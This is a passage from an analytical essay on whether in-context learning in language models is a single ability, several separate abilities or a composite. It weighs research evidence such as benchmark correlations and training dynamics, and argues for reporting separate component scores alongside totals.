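In another experiment, they fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that defined a label or term and asked a question that depended on the definition. With made-up labels, accuracy on three unseen classification datasets was 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on the original documents, but the exercises did not help with the word endings.

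This is better evidence for the third premise than any comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed one performance and checked whether the other changed too. But it doesn't support the split the argument was meant to defend. Made-up labels and made-up endings both require a model to learn a new mapping from the prompt, so both are task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense. If failure to transfer is a reason to split an ability, then task learning itself has to be split.

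Splitting has no obvious stopping point, and a separate construct for every format a model has practised would be useless. Training on the synthetic documents also improved the word endings in five models with seven or eight billion weights, but the gains did not carry over reliably to two other tests of combining rules. The training documents had the same form as the test, so the results may exaggerate how narrow such learning normally is.

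Yang, Guo and colleagues also conclude that a model acquires ICL as several capabilities, because different signs of it appear at different times. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word *many* in the question began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the misleading ending did. The model chose the correct form from four options more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the researchers estimate that it began to write the form unaided on at least 15% of prompts after about 3.6 trillion. But these could be stages in learning a single task, so they are weak evidence for splitting ICL into several abilities. The order in which the signs appeared also changed when the researchers replaced the word endings with short codes.

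Defenders of splitting can reply that the shared name leads people to expect transfer where there is none, whether or not there are exactly three constructs. Niu and colleagues similarly complain that researchers reach contradictory conclusions because they define ICL differently. The defenders' reply holds up even if the mechanisms overlap, but it supports using more precise terms and doesn't show how many abilities there are.

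### One ability, defined by what it does

Someone who defends unity can accept all these mechanisms and argue as follows:

1. What makes something an ability is what a system achieves, not how it achieves it.
2. In every case of ICL, a model uses the earlier part of a sequence to predict the later part better, in a way it acquired in training.
3. ICL is therefore one ability.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give the fullest account of the second premise, although they speak of a "spectrum of related capabilities" and not of a single ability. On their definition, a task involves ICL if the best possible predictor has a lower expected loss with the whole sequence so far than with only the current observation and its position:

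E[loss given o₁, …, o_t] < E[loss given o_t and t]

Here o_t is the observation at step t. The predictor on the right is given the position so that reciting a fixed sequence doesn't count.

Few-shot learning meets this definition, and so do following an instruction, playing a role, continuing a series of numbers and much ordinary language processing. For example, in *The keys to the old cabinet are*, the verb is plural to agree with *keys*, several words earlier, and *bank* means something different after a mention of a river. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that few-shot learning may have its roots in these simpler uses of context. Their definition also fits the token-loss difference, which counts every way context helps.

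*Nested Learning* (2025) also defines ICL as generally as it can, as the ability of a model to "adapt itself to and learn from a given ...". It explains ICL as a form of associative memory, so its account covers models that aren't transformers.

The first premise is defensible, since money is a useful category despite its many physical forms. But economists keep the category because it supports predictions. A definition of ICL should also support predictions, and this one doesn't by itself. GPT-3 and a program that guesses each word from the previous two both meet the definition, because both use context to lower their loss. Knowing this doesn't help anyone predict which one can label the film reviews.

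Lampinen and colleagues accept this. They note that simple word-counting models show a basic form of ICL without generalising in interesting ways, and that training on sequences where context helps does not guarantee a more general ability. They therefore propose studying generalisation along three partly distinct dimensions:

- What the model learns. It may only retrieve a task from training, or it may learn a new one.
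- How the prompt presents it. A model that learns a task from examples may or may not learn it from an instruction or an explanation.
- How the model applies it. A model that has learned a function on whole numbers may or may not be able to use it on fractions or letters, or describe it in code.

These dimensions provide most of the predictive power. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that no learner can succeed on tasks totally unrelated to its training, which is one reason something like the first dimension is necessary. Predicting performance requires knowing how the new task relates to the old ones, and the broad definition leaves that out.

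Lampinen and colleagues also respond to the objection that their definition makes the term empty. They expect most readers to agree that a model is learning if it reads a truly new definition and uses it to answer questions. They say it is a small step from there to working out which new character a pronoun refers to. This is a good reason to study the two together. But many small steps can add up to a large difference, and success at one end of the spectrum may be weak evidence of success at the other.

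Wurgaft and colleagues offer a form of unity that predicts more. In their theory, a model's prediction is a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors:

prediction = w·M + (1 − w)·G

M covers only the tasks seen in training, while G covers the whole range they came from. Training sets the weight w according to how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is.

Suppose M gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on familiar tasks and 0.1 on new ones, while G gives it 0.6 on both. A model with w = 0.8 gives the right answer a probability of 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.20 on new ones. With w = 0.2, the figures are 0.66 and 0.50. One principle covers both models, but predicting how either will do on a new task requires knowing its w, which measures how much it relies on M rather than G. The theory therefore supports reporting separate scores as much as it supports treating in-context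 learning as one ability. The evidence for the theory comes from controlled settings in which researchers know the training tasks.

The broad view is more useful for research on where ICL comes from and how its forms affect one another. For example, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model may ignore reversed labels because a more basic association between label and task interferes. They also suggest that different forms of ICL may share circuits, and cite the partial overlap that Davidson and colleagues found between the heads for instructions and those for examples. Researchers who treated each form as a separate subject might not look for these connections.

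### Do the scores rise and fall together?

Test results could also support the argument for unity. If one ability produces every ICL score, models that do well on one ICL test should do well on the others.

Scores on general benchmarks tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. This method looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found average correlations between benchmarks of 0.56 and 0.73. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which it interprets as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. None of these studies was designed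 to isolate ICL.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ICLEval*, provide more relevant scores. Their benchmark tests copying and rule learning separately and avoids tasks that depend on knowledge of the world. One copying test asks the model to finish a meaningless string that appeared earlier in a text. Another asks for the entry under a given key in a dictionary full of similar keys. The rule tests include learning to reorder words and learning to remove duplicates. The results for 19 models, with between 1.1 and 70 billion weights, give these correlations:

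| Pair of scores | Correlation across the 19 models |
|---|---|
| Order rules and statistics rules | 0.91 |
| Dictionary copying and order rules | 0.57 |
| Dictionary copying and copying in running text | −0.19 |

The two rule scores agree closely, but the two copying scores don't, with a correlation of −0.19. Chen and colleagues explain the results for running text mainly by the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.91 on the dictionary test but only 0.64 on running text, where the much smaller TinyLlama scored 0.89. Without the two Llama 3 models, the correlation between the copying scores rises to 0.31. Tokenization can therefore hide whatever the two copying tests have in common.

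A low correlation can also result from scores that hardly vary. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) compares how well a linear model and language models learned the same set of functions, and finds no significant correlation. But the linear model learned most of the functions perfectly, so its scores varied too little to make a strong correlation likely, however the language models learned them.

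High correlations don't settle the question either, because larger models with more training tend to be better at almost everything. The correlation of 0.91 could come from one ability to learn rules or from two abilities that both improve with scale. Following one model through training can separate abilities that correlate across models. In Baichuan2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that ICLEval scores stopped improving after about 220 billion tokens, while scores on trivia questions kept rising.

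Tests may also correlate because they share a step. A model that can't understand the reviews will do badly whether the labels are *positive* and *negative* or *foo* and *bar*, even if it handles the two kinds of label quite differently.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked recognition and learning through training. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract labels. They counted "competition" whenever one score rose and the other fell by more than a percentage point between two snapshots. In some models, this happened more than half the time.

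The result is weaker evidence for two abilities than it seems, because independent random fluctuations would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The scores also aren't independent, since false pairs mislead better learners more, which can lower their recognition score. Wang and colleagues also found that models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy, with a correlation of −0.59. Size may explain some of this, since competition was generally weaker in the larger Pythia models.

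### One ability made of parts

The argument for a composite ability gives both sides something:

1. Many tasks need more than one of copying, recognition and learning.
2. Tasks and models depend on these parts to different degrees.
3. The same parts recur from task to task.
4. Few-shot accuracy therefore measures an ability made of those parts.

The film reviews support the first premise. In the circuit that Gao and Gao describe, the model has to recognise praise, use the label stored with earlier praise and copy it, and no single step produces the answer. The capitals prompt also needs at least two steps, identifying the task and recalling the city.

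Pan and colleagues' detailed results support the second. With 32 examples, the 30-billion-weight OPT model scored 54% with random labels and 45% with abstract ones on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs. On tweets about atheism, it scored 32% with random labels and 47% with abstract ones. The model seems to have depended more on recognition for SICK and more on learning for the tweets.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that reducing the number of examples from three to one barely changed scores on standard benchmarks in models with up to a billion weights. Those benchmarks probably measure little of what such models learn from the additional examples.

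A task can be described as 70% recognition and 30% learning only if the two contributions add together. Suppose a model identifies praise correctly 90% of the time, and then retrieves the right label 80% of the time. If both steps have to succeed, it gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the reviews right, and no particular share of that 72% belongs to either step. We can still measure how much each step affects the result. Accuracy falls by eight points if the first step drops from 90% to 80%, and by nine if the second drops from 80% to 70%.

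A critic could also say that every ability is composite. Labelling a review requires reading English, but nobody lists English as a part of ICL. The answer to this objection has to come from the third premise, because a part is worth naming only if it turns up in other tasks and helps predict performance on them. Some parts meet this standard. The six heads that supply the extra step in off-by-one addition also help with a letter-shifting cipher, and Yang, Guo and colleagues' exercises improved the use of made-up labels on datasets not included in the exercises. But the same exercises made no difference to results on the word endings, so the parts recur over a limited range, and "task learning" may be too broad a name for one of them.

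The parts also don't have to depend on one another. Zhao and colleagues took two datasets whose tasks models had failed to recognise and filled the prompts with the examples most similar to the query. The models still didn't recognise the tasks. This result, at least for those datasets, is a reason to measure example similarity and task recognition separately.

Defenders of splitting will argue that copying must be an ability in its own right because it can finish a repeated string without recognition or learning. The composite view can accept this, since one part of a larger ability can also be useful by itself. On this view, the repeated string tests one part, while the film reviews test several parts working together.

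### Dividing by purpose

The pragmatic argument gives up the search for a single correct number:

1. Whether two performances count as one ability depends on how much detail matters and which predictions people want to make.
2. People test ICL for different purposes.
3. The right division for a test is therefore the simplest one that gives its users reliable predictions.

The first premise is plausible, since induction heads and reader heads can count as one mechanism or two, depending on how detailed the description is. The second is plainly true, because a company that wants to sort its mail and a researcher who studies how circuits form need different things from a test.

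People who name a purpose for a test commit themselves to predictions that can turn out wrong, so inventing a purpose isn't enough to defend a test. If a company chooses a model by its few-shot accuracy and the model then fails on the company's own mail, the test was bad for that purpose.

A more serious difficulty is that people reuse scores for purposes they weren't made for. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports ICLEval as a single accuracy over 2,040 items, of which 290 test copying and 1,750 test rule learning. A ten-point improvement in copying raises this accuracy by 1.4 points, while the same improvement in rule learning raises it by 8.6. Chen and colleagues instead averaged six scores, two of them for copying, so a ten-point improvement in both copying scores raises the average by 3.3 points. Two people could therefore quote "the ICLEval score" and disagree about which model is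 better. Publishing the separate scores along with any total lets later readers choose weights that suit their purposes.

### Prompts that isolate a part

The four arguments lead to different tests. Someone who favours splitting would publish separate scores and no total. A defender of unity would want one total from a wide range of tasks, including ones that use instructions and explanations as well as examples. Someone who holds the composite view would report both a total and a score for each part. On the pragmatic view, the choice depends on which scores have predicted the performance that matters.

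No prompt isolates a part perfectly, but several come close enough to be useful:

| Prompt | What the score mainly reflects | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A random string that repeats | Copying | How the tokenizer splits the string |
| Examples with familiar labels assigned at random | Recognition | False pairs can mislead a good learner |
| Examples with arbitrary labels, reassigned for each prompt | Learning the labels | How well the model understands the inputs |
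| Definitions and a conflicting example | Whether the model copies or applies the definitions | Whether it can build a form it hasn't seen |

Each score also needs a baseline without the examples or other context. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that few-shot scores on standard benchmarks mix ICL with knowledge from training, so a model may fail because it lacks the facts. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark built around new or obscure information, checks for the opposite problem, that a model may succeed without using the context. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks when the context was removed, so success on the full tasks depends almost entirely on the context.

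Another check is to remove some examples and leave the rest. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, remove either the 10% of examples most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, and compare the results:

sample learning ratio = average over prompt lengths of (score without the least similar / score without the most similar)

If a model scores 80 without the least similar examples and 64 without the most similar, the ratio at that length is 1.25, which suggests that the model depends on finding close matches. The ratio was well above 1 for most classification tasks and close to 1 for mathematics and summarisation. Zou and colleagues conclude that tasks with a ratio close to 1 require a model to learn from all the examples. But a model that ignored the examples would also have a ratio of 1, and they found that additional distinct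 examples did little to improve performance on some of these tasks.

### Equal scores, different profiles

Models with nearly the same average score can differ widely on particular kinds of task. ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA2-13B averaged 0.58 and 0.59 on ICLEval, but ChatGLM3-6B was better at dictionary copying (0.70 against 0.47) and LLaMA2-13B was better at order rules (0.72 against 0.54). In Zou and colleagues' tests, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2-7B averaged 53.9 and 53.2 on tasks where similar examples are enough, but 34.9 and 40.7 on tasks that seem to need all the examples.

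Two imaginary models show how a profile can predict failures. Both label film reviews with 85% accuracy when the prompt contains 20 correct examples with ordinary labels:

| Test on film reviews | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 85% | 85% |
| No examples, only the two possible labels | 80% | 55% |
| Random labels | 84% | 60% |
| *Foo* and *bar* | 54% | 84% |
| Reversed labels, marked by the reversed rule | 20% | 78% |

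Model A recognises the task but learns almost nothing from the pairs, while model B learns from the pairs but makes little use of what the labels normally mean. If a company wants to sort customer messages into complaints and praise under its own codes, K1 and K2, model A should do little better than guessing and model B should do well.

If the company uses ordinary labels but an employee has mislabelled a third of the examples, model B's performance should drop more than model A's. Model B should also do worse than model A when there is room for only one or two examples. If the company uses *positive* to mean any message that needs a reply, model A will probably keep sorting by sentiment, however many examples it is given.

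The 85% score is enough for a user who wants to label more film reviews with ordinary labels and reliable examples. One score would also be enough if the parts always improved together in the models being considered, though the user would have to check that. A profile is needed when the labels, the number of examples or their reliability will change, or when someone needs to know why a model failed. The profile also has to come from a similar task. The OPT model did better with random labels on one dataset and with abstract labels on another, so model A's profile on film reviews might not hold for customer messages.
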